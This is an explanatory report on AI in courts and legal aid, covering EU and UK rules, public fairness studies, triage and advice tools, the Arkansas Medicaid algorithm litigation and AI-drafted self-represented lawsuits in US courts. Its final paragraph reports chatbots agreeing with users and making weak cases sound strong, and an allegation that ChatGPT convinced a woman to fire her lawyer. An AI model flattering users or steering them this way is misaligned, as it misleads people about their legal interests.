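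Organisations used to need one of the exceptions before they could automate a decision. Now they can usually automate first and leave it to the people affected to object, which many never do. The change may matter more for lenders and employers than for welfare agencies, which could often rely on a law authorising their decisions. British courts also don't have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit, so a British customer in CK's position couldn't be sure of the same result.

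The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by how risky their use is. It classes as high-risk any system meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A tool like Learned Hand would probably fall into this category if a European court used it to draft rulings, but software that only removes names from judgments would not. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design systems that people can oversee and override. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. This right applies even if a human makes the final decision, so it covers many cases that Article 22 leaves out.

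Most of these duties are not yet in force for courts. An amending law moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the Act should take full effect in 2028. Until the duties apply, people in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and ordinary rights of appeal.

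Courts' own rules mostly tell judges how to use AI and give litigants few new rights. Updated guidance from October 2025 holds judges in England and Wales personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name, but generally doesn't require them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. A litigant may therefore never learn that AI summarised her papers. Scotland's courts service is more restrictive and, Sargeant reports, is neither using nor considering AI for judicial decision-making.

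India's draft ban on decisions based only on algorithmic output has the same problem as the word "solely" in Article 22. A judge who spends two minutes reading an AI-written decision before signing it arguably complies with the ban, despite having hardly decided the case. India's draft also bans risk scores, which is easier to enforce because a court can more easily check whether a judge received a score than how hard the judge thought about the case.

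### What people think of machines in court

People can have a legal way to contest a decision and still not feel fairly treated. Researchers mostly study that feeling with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. They change who or what makes the decision and ask participants how fair the process seems.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants judged the fairness of decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. When a human had the final say, even one who barely reviewed the recommendation, the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among black liberals.

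British participants were much less accepting of AI in an experiment where it had a smaller role. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) asked some participants to read about an ordinary appeal to the tribunal that hears benefits disputes, and others to read about an appeal in which AI summarised the case papers for the judge. In a second experiment, AI recorded and summarised the hearing instead. About 1,200 people took part in each experiment. Sargeant reports the results.

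| What the AI did | Participants' view | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarised the papers | The process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Summarised the papers | The judge could make an informed decision (strongly agree) | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Summarised the hearing | The process ensured fairness | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Summarised the hearing | The judge could make an informed decision | 30.4% | 19.0% |

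Many participants saw the AI as an inappropriate shortcut for a judge, or worried that nobody would consider the case carefully. Some suspected that the government might use it to manipulate the outcome.

In one experiment, 57.9% of people thought the ordinary process without AI was fair, but in the other only 23.3% did. The experiments may have described that process differently, or the figures may count different answers as agreement. Comparing people within each experiment is therefore safer than concluding that summarising papers is far less popular than summarising hearings.

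In the United States, Fine and colleagues (2025) asked 1,800 people about judges who used no AI, used it as a supplement, or relied on it entirely. Participants preferred judges who used no AI and rated those who relied on it entirely lowest. Black participants gave somewhat higher ratings for legitimacy and procedural justice overall than white and Hispanic participants did. Black participants who believed that a judge trusted AI also tended to trust it more themselves, and this link was weaker in other groups. Fine and colleagues suggest that some people may think AI could correct human bias.

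Flanagan and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,246 people in Kenya about a judge who received legal analysis from either a human or an AI law clerk. Participants rated the two decisions about equally legitimate and, on average, accepted the decision made with AI.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the studies compared AI with different things. In Kenya, the AI replaced a human clerk who helped the judge. In the British experiment, the AI did some of the reading that people expect a judge to do. Someone might be happy for a judge to use an AI clerk instead of a human one, but still want the judge to read their letter.

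The same distinction may explain why giving a human the final say reassured people in Chen and colleagues' experiments but not in the British ones. A recommendation gives the judge something extra to consider, while a summary comes between the judge and what the claimant has to say. If Lind and Tyler are right that people want an authority to listen to them, a summary could bother them more than a recommendation, even though it has less direct influence on the result.

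However, human review seems to reassure British people in other settings. Sargeant describes a 2026 study by Jed Meers and colleagues on AI that takes notes for social workers. Participants trusted AI notes that a person had checked about as much as handwritten ones, but rated unchecked AI notes lower. Tribunal judges could similarly tell claimants that they read the original papers as well as the summary, though reading both would reduce the time saved.

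Trust in existing institutions probably matters too. People who expect judges to be corrupt or careless may welcome a machine that people who trust judges see as a poor substitute. This could explain part of the difference between Britain and Kenya, but how much is unclear because the studies also differed in the court, the task and the wording.

The two findings about black participants may be compatible, though they seem to conflict. In Fine and colleagues' study, black participants gave higher ratings on average across all three kinds of judging, which doesn't show that they preferred an AI judge. Chen and colleagues' result concerns how much a human reviewer reassured black liberals in particular. People who distrust both algorithms and judges wouldn't gain much confidence from having a judge check an algorithm, but neither study tested this explanation directly.

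All these participants were judging a story about someone else. They had no money or liberty at stake, and they hadn't waited months for a hearing, so they had less reason to value a faster one. Jonathan Sumption predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine, but these participants hadn't lost a case themselves. Attitudes could also change once AI becomes routine in court, or once newspapers report a serious mistake. Sargeant found almost no research tracking trust over time after a court introduces AI. The vignettes are good evidence that people's first reactions depend on what the AI does, but weak evidence of how real claimants would behave.

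### When a process looks fairer than it is

Chen and colleagues found that people were insensitive to how carefully a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. They warn that this could encourage "human-washing", in which an agency adds a token reviewer to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

For example, suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 150 of them wrongly. In one office, an official spends ten minutes on each file, about 167 hours in total, and corrects 90 of the mistakes. In another, an official spends ten seconds on each file, less than three hours in total, and corrects five. If the public considers the two procedures equally fair, the second office can save staff time without losing any trust, but it leaves 85 more people wrongly refused.

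A process can also be fairer than it looks. An AI summary might draw a judge's attention to a doctor's letter that she would otherwise have missed. A claimant with a good case would then be more likely to win, even though the British experiments suggest that many people would think less of the process. Courts shouldn't ignore that reaction, because people who feel unfairly treated may be less willing to accept the result, or to appeal when they should. But the reaction isn't evidence that the summaries are bad. A court would have to test that by comparing them with the original papers.

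Courts that want to keep public confidence also have an incentive to say little about their use of AI, since people can't object to a summary they don't know about. The Los Angeles court wouldn't say whether litigants know it is testing Learned Hand. Telling them might make the process less popular, but a tenant who knows the judge is working from a summary can ask whether it mentions the broken boiler.

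## AI in legal aid and advice services

Few people could spend years in court over a phone contract, as CK did. Those without money depend on legal aid offices and advice charities. These organisations now use AI to help more people, and they also defend people whom software has harmed.

### Sorting requests for help

People who ask for legal help often don't know what kind of legal problem they have. A man may write that his boss stopped giving him shifts after he complained about a broken ladder, and someone has to recognise this as an employment case before the right lawyer can take it. This sorting, called triage, takes a lot of staff time.

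Justice Connect, an Australian charity that arranges free legal help, trained a model to help triage requests. *Semi-automatic Triage of Requests for Free Legal Assistance* (Mistica, Lau and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. A group of 243 lawyers labelled 4,062 real requests, choosing from 33 labels such as "family law" and "not a legal issue". The researchers used the labelled requests to train BERT, an early Google model for analysing text. For each new request, the model estimates the probability of every label and suggests those that reach 50%.

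The researchers measured how well this worked with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's suggestions that the lawyers agreed with) and recall (the share of the lawyers' labels that the model found). The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it gives a result closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would. For example, the model found only 3 of the 20 intellectual property problems but never used that label wrongly, so its recall was 15% and its precision was 100%. An ordinary average would be 0.58, but the F1 score was 0.26.

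| Who asked for help | Requests | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 3,154 | 78% | 59% | 0.671 |
| People over 65 | 102 | 71% | 44% | 0.540 |
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | 54 | 72% | 57% | 0.638 |
| People who were homeless or at risk of it | 175 | 80% | 59% | 0.681 |
| People on low incomes | 1,686 | 80% | 61% | 0.691 |

The model missed more than half of the labels lawyers gave to older people's requests. The types of problem they had don't explain this, because the model also did worse for them in areas it usually handled well. In family law, its F1 score was 0.545 for older people and 0.793 overall. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because an area of law needed only five requests from older people to be included. The smaller gap for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people could easily be due to chance.

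The model performed slightly better than average for poor and homeless people, so it didn't perform poorly for every disadvantaged group. It performed worst on rare problems. The data contained only one request about native title, which concerns Indigenous people's rights to land, and the model missed it.

Justice Connect now has much more data. Its article *How sector-powered AI is helping people find the right legal help sooner* (2026) reports that lawyers have labelled nearly 22,000 samples and that fewer people now give up before they finish asking for help. The article gives no figures for that improvement and doesn't compare age groups, so it's unclear whether the extra data has fixed the problem for older people.

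Better sorting also doesn't increase the number of clients an office can represent. Suppose 100 tenants with good cases contact an office that can represent 30 of them. If a new model sends 80 of them to the housing team instead of 60, the team will still represent 30. The other tenants may benefit from learning sooner that they need to look elsewhere, but no more of them will have a lawyer at their hearing.

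### Drafting answers for advisers

Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, uses AI later in the process. Its advisers cover everything from debt to divorce, and when they get stuck they ask a supervisor. A group of its offices in north-west England worked with a British government AI team to build Caddy, which drafts the supervisor's reply. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes the steps:

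1. The client explains the problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser puts a question to Caddy.
3. Caddy searches trusted sources, such as Citizens Advice's own guidance and the government's website, and drafts a response.
4. A supervisor reviews the draft before the adviser sees it.

Caddy, an AI tool, drafts answers for advisers, but the client always talks to a person. According to the government's page on the tool, supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts unchanged, and advisers got their answers in about four minutes. Advisers who used Caddy were twice as likely to report feeling confident in their advice, and "1.5 times more likely to resolve client issues".

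These figures come from a randomised trial in which each question went either to Caddy or straight to a supervisor. But the government has published only the headline results, and Sargeant points out that these omit the sample size, the methods and clients' experiences. The team wrote in a blog post that the trial "wasn't without issues" and promised to discuss them later, but no follow-up had appeared when her review came out in July 2026. By then Caddy was in six local offices, with a national rollout planned for this year.

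The number of questions supervisors can handle with the tool depends on how long they spend checking its drafts. Suppose a supervisor takes ten minutes to answer a question herself and three minutes to check a draft. If she has to discard one draft in five and answer the question herself, she spends five minutes per question on average and can handle 12 an hour instead of six. She could handle far more by glancing at each draft for 30 seconds, but she would catch fewer mistakes, and this would still look like an improvement in a study that measured only speed.

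The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, uses AI to draft the letters that confirm what an adviser told a client. The charity's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that in pilots covering more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send and another 47% needed only minimal edits. This is a good use for a language model because the adviser knows what was said and can spot mistakes quickly.

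### Answering the public directly

Some services let people use the software without an adviser. JusticeBot, which academics built for disputes between landlords and tenants in Québec, leads users through a fixed series of questions. A tenant with a broken boiler might be asked whether she told the landlord in writing, and how long ago. The program then explains which rules seem to apply and shows earlier decisions in similar cases. It can't invent a case because it doesn't generate text, but it also can't help with problems its designers left out.

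People have used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times. In surveys that Sargeant cites, 63% of users felt they understood their situation better and 89% would recommend it. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure whether users got better legal outcomes, such as whether tenants kept their homes.

Beagle+, a chatbot run by the People's Law School in British Columbia, uses a language model that draws on a library of checked legal information. Its developers report that it was about 70% accurate on 42 challenging questions before launch, and over 99% accurate on 5,300 later conversations that lawyers reviewed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first test used deliberately hard questions and the second used whatever people asked. The later result is still very good, probably in large part because of the lawyers' constant corrections.

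Alaska's courts had less capacity for this kind of checking. They built a chatbot to help people with probate, the process of settling a dead person's estate. The team began testing it on 91 questions but couldn't keep up with reviewing the answers, so they cut the list to 16. Even if the chatbot answered all 16 correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, compared with about 3% for a perfect score on 91 questions. The chatbot is now live, and Sargeant found no published accuracy results.

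An accurate tool can still distress its users or get a poor rating from them. EQUALS, an early British program, explained disability rights to people with mental health problems. Seven of the 22 people who tested it learned that mental illness could count as a disability, but three testers became distressed, and the researchers thought two shouldn't use it alone. A chatbot for a children's legal centre in Wales scored up to 0.98 out of 1 on classifying messages, but the 14 people who tried it gave it only 5 out of 10 for understanding them. If Lind and Tyler are right about why people want a hearing, some users will still want a person to listen to them when a chatbot has classified their problem correctly.

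### Whether clients end up better off

Lawyers who use AI tend to like it. *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025) describes a study in which 91 people, mostly legal aid workers, received paid AI tools for up to two months. Participants mainly used the tools for lower-risk tasks, such as summarising documents, writing first drafts and turning legal language into plain English. Afterwards, 90% said they were more productive, though Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* reports that only a quarter said the increase was medium to high.

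All 91 participants in Chien and Kim's study had the AI tools, so there was no group without AI to compare them with. Some were randomly assigned extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, and they did significantly better on a range of measures. Women were much less likely than men to use or value AI before the study, but the difference had disappeared by the end. The results are good evidence that legal aid offices should train their staff as well as buy software. They don't show how many more clients got help or whether any of those clients won their cases.

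Sargeant found no study showing that any AI tool in or around the British justice system had changed the outcome of a person's legal problem. Of the 45 tools she counted, seven have a published evaluation, one has an evaluation in progress and 37 have none. Among the 27 tools already in use, 22 have none. Governments evaluated three of the seven themselves, and a vendor commissioned the evaluation of another.

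The tools may make a difference, but hardly anyone has checked. Tashea (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, finds the same lack of evaluation internationally and gives some reasons for it. Evaluators have no agreed definition of success, so they often measure efficiency or count website visits. Many tools help with only one step, such as filling in a form, and their developers never find out how the case ended. Randomised trials are also expensive and slow.

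The Centre for Homelessness Impact and its partners are running a trial in London of Housing Helper, a chatbot that assesses people's housing problems, gives advice and drafts letters to landlords or the council. They are testing whether it reduces "homelessness duties owed", meaning cases in which the council has a legal duty to help someone who is homeless or about to be. Results should arrive in spring 2027.

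The measure could be misleading, however. Suppose 100 tenants in each half of the trial face eviction. Without the chatbot, 40 become homeless and 20 of them ask the council for help. With it, 30 become homeless, but the chatbot tells them their rights and 27 ask for help. The council would then owe a duty to seven more people, although ten fewer had lost their homes. The researchers would need to find out where the tenants were living as well as what the council owed them.

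### An algorithm that cut home care in Arkansas

Legal aid lawyers also challenge automated decisions in court. Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man with cerebral palsy, needs help with eating, dressing and moving. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) explains that Medicaid paid his parents for 56 hours of care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. In 2016, after the state started using an algorithm to set the hours, it tried to cut them to 32.

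Nurses still visited people and asked more than 280 questions, but they no longer decided how much care to give. The algorithm used the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours of care. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says the federal government had approved the state's new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. The argument that such a tool is more consistent has some force, since two nurses might well have given Ledgerwood different hours.

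Kevin De Liban and his colleagues at Legal Aid of Arkansas took on the case after disabled people began calling the office in large numbers. They set out what they had learned in a fact sheet, Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*:

- The department had lost the data it had used to decide how many hours each group should get.
- The official in charge and his senior staff testified that they couldn't explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.
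- The department's software and the founder of the grouping system got different results for the same client.
- A review by the department in May 2016 found that 47% of people in the programme, or about 4,000, had lost hours.

The fact sheet comes from one side of a lawsuit, but much of it relies on what the department admitted in court. The department had no figures on how large the cuts were or how much other people had gained. People whose hours went up had no reason to call a lawyer, so the cases of Legal Aid's clients can't show whether the algorithm was worse than the nurses on average, only how badly it could fail. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban's account of the campaign, describes people left lying in their own waste and getting bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

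Ledgerwood first appealed individually and won in June 2016 because the department hadn't properly explained the cut, but the win protected only him. A federal lawsuit continued on behalf of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose care hours the department wanted to cut from 46 to 35. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that her son dropped her own appeal to keep the lawsuit going. After a three-day trial, and 11 days before Jacobs died, the judge ruled that the department couldn't reduce her care until it adequately explained the cut to her.

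In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others sued in a state court with a different argument, that the department had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public what it was changing. This closely resembles Citron's complaint about programmers who make rules unnoticed. The court temporarily stopped the cuts for these seven people, and the department appealed.

The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the court found that the seven plaintiffs were likely to win, that the cuts would do them irreparable harm, and that they didn't have to go through individual appeals first. The last point matters for anyone challenging software, because 4,000 separate appeals might never have addressed the rule that caused all the cuts. In May 2018 the lower court barred the department from using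 the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

But the ruling concerned public notice, not how much care people needed, so the department could bring the algorithm back by following the right procedure. It tried to do so almost immediately, and legislators approved an emergency rule that same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The lower court held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that decision. De Liban writes that the legislature later told the state to get rid of the algorithm, after a campaign that also included public meetings, clients' videos and television reports.

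In 2019 the state introduced a simpler system that also used algorithms. De Liban says that the system classed 30% of people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Three people sued after the state removed one of them from the programme and cut the care of the other two. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023) reports that the state paid $460,000, including legal costs, and agreed to improve the programme for all of its roughly 11,000 participants.

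The legal fight lasted seven years and covered two systems. For the federal case alone, Legal Aid asked the court for about $160,000 in fees and costs, and got $83,787. The amount requested comes to about $40 for each of the 4,000 people who had lost hours of care, but none of them could have brought the case for $40. Appealing individually was also risky. People could keep their old hours during an appeal if they filed within ten days, but if they lost, they owed the state for the extra care.

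Legal aid lawyers are still bringing cases like this. TechTonic Justice, which De Liban later founded, has joined Legal Aid of Nebraska and others in suing the state over an algorithm that cuts home care for people with developmental disabilities, according to the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*.

### A second-class service for the poor?

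Drew Simshaw's *Access to A.I. Justice* considers three ways AI could leave rich and poor people with different standards of legal help. Expensive law firms might be the only ones able to use AI well. AI might change so little that many people still get no help. Or poor people might get only an inferior AI service while everyone else keeps their lawyers.

Legal aid offices seem less likely than they once did to wait for richer firms to adopt AI first. LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) describes a survey in which legal aid offices were ahead of other lawyers in adopting AI. However, a software vendor ran the survey, and adopting a tool doesn't mean using it well.

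Scheree Gilchrist of Legal Aid of North Carolina said in the survey that AI is "a force multiplier", and that her profession will never be able to "lawyer ourselves" out of the crisis. Her office automates an early step in its work so that its 200 lawyers can spend more time in court. AI could plausibly free up lawyers' time, but the likely savings are much smaller than the shortage. If 1,000 eligible people ask an office for help, it has to turn away 490 at the average rate for organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation. If AI saves every lawyer a fifth of their time, the office can help about 640 people instead of 510, which is a big improvement, but it still turns away about 360.

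Chien and Kim similarly expect larger gains from tools that legal aid lawyers design for the public than from giving AI to the lawyers themselves, and they suggest a voluntary certificate for legal aid chatbots that meet a quality standard. But Simshaw's fear of an inferior service is most realistic for tools that people use directly. With Caddy, a person is involved in every conversation, which limits how many people it can help. A chatbot can respond to everyone a legal aid office turns away, but some of those people need a lawyer.

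Volokh's reply that a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than none holds for those 360 people if the chatbot is reasonably accurate and flags problems it can't handle. It no longer holds if the government uses the chatbot to justify cutting the office's budget, because the 640 would then start to lose their lawyers. Whether AI creates a second-class service therefore depends partly on what funders do with the savings.

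The Arkansas case also shows that an office relying on a chatbot might miss a problem its clients share. About 100 people contacted Legal Aid over roughly a year, or one in 40 of those who had lost hours, and that was enough for the lawyers to see that the callers had the same problem and to look for its cause. A chatbot could have told each of them how to appeal, perhaps very well, without anyone noticing the pattern. An office could reduce this risk by having lawyers read a sample of the conversations each week and look for sudden increases in one kind of problem. Software could count the cases, and might spot a pattern sooner than a busy receptionist would. But the office would still need enough lawyers to spend years in court after finding a pattern.

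## People who go to court with a chatbot instead of a lawyer

A tenant whom legal aid turns away can ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to explain her rights and write her court papers. Unlike with Caddy, no supervisor checks the answers. Much of the evidence on how people who do this fare comes from the US federal courts. This is surprising, because suing there costs $405, about twice the usual fee in a state court, and judges reject complaints that don't give enough facts to make the claim plausible.

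### A sudden rise in lawsuits without lawyers

For almost two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counted 29,323 for 2026 as of May. Even if that count began in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, it implies about 44,000 a year.

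Nearly all the growth came from people who sue. The number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The rise was steepest in the kinds of cases that people often brought without a lawyer even before ChatGPT, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The numbers hardly changed in patent and other complex cases.

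Vermont is an extreme example. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Immigrants whose applications have been waiting for years can ask a federal court to order the government to decide, and online forums began recommending Vermont's court because it was fast. One widely shared guide told readers to have Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. These petitions are close to an ideal use of a chatbot because they all request the same simple order and barely vary.

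Shah and Levy looked for AI directly by running 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably underrepresents those written by people without one, so the share of self-represented people who use AI could be much higher than 18%.

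Evidence from state courts, which hear more than 90% of American civil cases, is only starting to appear. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties.

Federal cases also produce more paperwork. In the first 180 days of a self-represented case, courts used to record an average of 16.9 motions, orders and other entries, but by the second quarter of 2025 the average was 23.3. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose 158%. The average for cases with lawyers rose less, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Judges haven't yet taken any longer to finish cases.

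### How the cases end

Shah and Levy also compared how self-represented cases ended before and after ChatGPT's release, counting only those that ended within 180 days.

| Result | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented person lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented person won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

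They conclude that little has changed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* finds signs of improvement in the same figures, because people lose less often and settle more often. But it leaves out the rise in dismissals, which are usually losses for plaintiffs too. Dismissals and losses together fell from about 79% to 76%, so the improvement is about half as large as the drop in losses alone.

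Settlements aren't always good news either, since a defendant may pay a small sum to get rid of an expensive opponent. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), an employers' lawyer says these cases cost 10% to 15% more to defend. Another says her opponents were answering her filings within an hour.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared complaints that look AI-written with others from the same period. He scored 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, mostly about civil rights and various federal statutes, on three features typical of AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. He set the threshold for looking AI-written using complaints from before ChatGPT's release, some of which also crossed it. After the release, the share above the threshold rose by 13.9 percentage points among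 complaints that people wrote freely instead of on a court form.

| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| First appearance of this plaintiff in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court waived the fee | 27.3% | 24.4% |

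The AI-flagged complaints look more like a lawyer's work but do worse. The win rates are almost no evidence, though, because they come from about three wins in 47 judgments for the flagged complaints and 28 in 333 for the comparison group. The high share of first-time plaintiffs suggests that a few obsessive litigants don't account for the pattern.

The small difference in fee waivers could be due to chance, so AI doesn't seem to be reaching mainly the poorest plaintiffs. Among all self-represented plaintiffs, the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but there are now far more plaintiffs, so more poor people are suing. Applied to Cohen-Sasson's quarterly averages, those rates imply that the number with waivers rose by about 30%, from roughly 1,760 a quarter to 2,310, while the number without them rose by about 70%.

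Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, sued four universities after they rejected his son. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none would take the cases. He and his son used AI to write the complaints, and this summer he partly defeated an attempt to have one of them dismissed.

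### Did AI cause this?

Neither study can prove that ChatGPT was the cause, and both say so. ChatGPT became available to all Americans at once, so there is no comparison group without it. The difference in dismissals is just as hard to interpret, because people who use AI may bring different cases from those who don't.

Suppose 100 people would sue with or without AI. Judges would dismiss 54 of their cases if they wrote the complaints alone, but only 50 if they used AI to write better ones. AI also encourages another 60 people with weaker cases to sue, and judges dismiss 48 of those. AI has helped four people in the first group avoid dismissal and led 12 others to bring cases that survived. But judges dismiss 61% of the AI-assisted complaints (98 of 160), compared with 54% without AI, so AI appears to hurt people's chances.

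Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a partial comparison group because most already represented themselves and few can freely use a chatbot. A change in how a court records cases, for instance, should have affected the figures for prisoners too. Between 2022 and 2025, self-representation across 89 federal districts rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. There was no rise in California's small claims courts, where plaintiffs fill in a one-page form and have little to draft. Both results fit the idea that AI made complaints easier to write.

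However, a comparison with prisoners can't rule out causes that affect only people outside prison, and Georgetown Law proposes two. The first is economic hardship. Household debt has grown, and people who can't pay a credit card bill get sued and can't afford a lawyer. This probably matters in state courts, but it doesn't fit the federal figures well, because the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell. Georgetown Law also says self-represented people's share of the federal docket rose from 10% to 14% after the 2008 financial crisis. In Zhang and colleagues' data, which may count cases differently, the share never rose above 12.1% between 2005 and 2022.

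The second, more serious rival explanation is that the federal government has stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new cases and lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. Most of the increase relative to prisoners came in fiscal 2025, and civil rights cases account for much of it. But the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the change of government.

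Georgetown Law's objection to AI detectors is weaker. Detectors can mistake the prose of non-native English speakers for a chatbot's, and they can miss AI text that someone has reworded. But Shah and Levy tested theirs on 800 real complaints from before ChatGPT and got only one false alarm, and missed AI text would make their estimate too low. The growth in AI writing is therefore fairly certain. It is less clear whether AI is producing lawsuits that nobody would otherwise have brought, a question Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts raised with Law360. AI probably explains a good part of the rise, given the timing and the kinds of case, but nobody yet knows how much.

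### More winners and many more losers

If chatbots lead more people to sue, more people can win even if the win rate stays low. Suppose 1,000 people a year sue without a lawyer and 5% of them win. If filings rise by half and the win rate holds, 75 people win instead of 50. The number who don't win rises from 950 to 1,425, which is 19 more for each additional winner. Fewer people would win than before only if the win rate fell below about 3.3%.

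The real figures look better than this if settlements count as successes. Within 180 days of filing, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. There were about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement, though nobody knows how many of the settlements were worth having.

The court's work grows faster than the number of cases because the number of entries per case is rising too. At 16.9 early entries per case, 1,000 cases produce about 17,000 entries. At 23.3, 1,500 cases produce about 35,000. Congress sets the number of federal judges and rarely increases it. Arbel (2025) warns in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that losses in the delivery of justice could cancel out gains in access to it. If delays start to grow, people with strong cases will wait longer too.

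Lind and Tyler's research suggests that some plaintiffs would value being heard in court even if they lost. But nearly half of the AI-flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, so those plaintiffs had little chance to be heard. A few people may also lose cases that a lawyer would have won. James Tyminski, who represents defendants in Ohio, told Law360 about a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, apparently with AI, until the court threw out her case. He thinks she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

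### Where a chatbot's advice goes wrong

A man tells a chatbot that his employer fired him because of his age. The chatbot writes a complaint with three accurate pages on age discrimination law. The complaint doesn't mention that he was 61, that a 28-year-old replaced him, or that his manager had joked about his retirement. He never typed in those facts, and a lawyer would have asked about them. Cohen-Sasson suggests, but hasn't tested, that gaps like this could explain why complaints with more citations do worse, since judges want plausible facts more than case law.

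A capable chatbot doesn't necessarily help the people who use it, as a medical experiment shows. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of an illness. The chatbots identified a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the descriptions directly, but people who consulted the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. The users often left out details or didn't recognise the right answer. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

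People who ask a chatbot for legal help can easily forget to say where they live. A tenant in California has ten court days to answer an eviction lawsuit, while one in Florida has five, so a Florida tenant who relies on the Californian deadline can lose by default. People can also choose the wrong court. Federal courts hear disputes under federal law, or between people from different states over more than $75,000, so someone who sues her local landlord there over an ordinary deposit will have her case dismissed, however good her claim is. Choosing the wrong court doesn't seem to explain most of the gap in Cohen-Sasson's study, though, because dismissals for lack of jurisdiction made up only a small and uncertain part of it.

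People may also trust the advice too much. Eike Schneiders and colleagues found in 2025 that people who didn't know who had written legal advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and one that accepts a user's account may make a weak case sound strong. A lawyer who thinks a case is hopeless will usually say so, partly because she doesn't want to spend months on it. Strom reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

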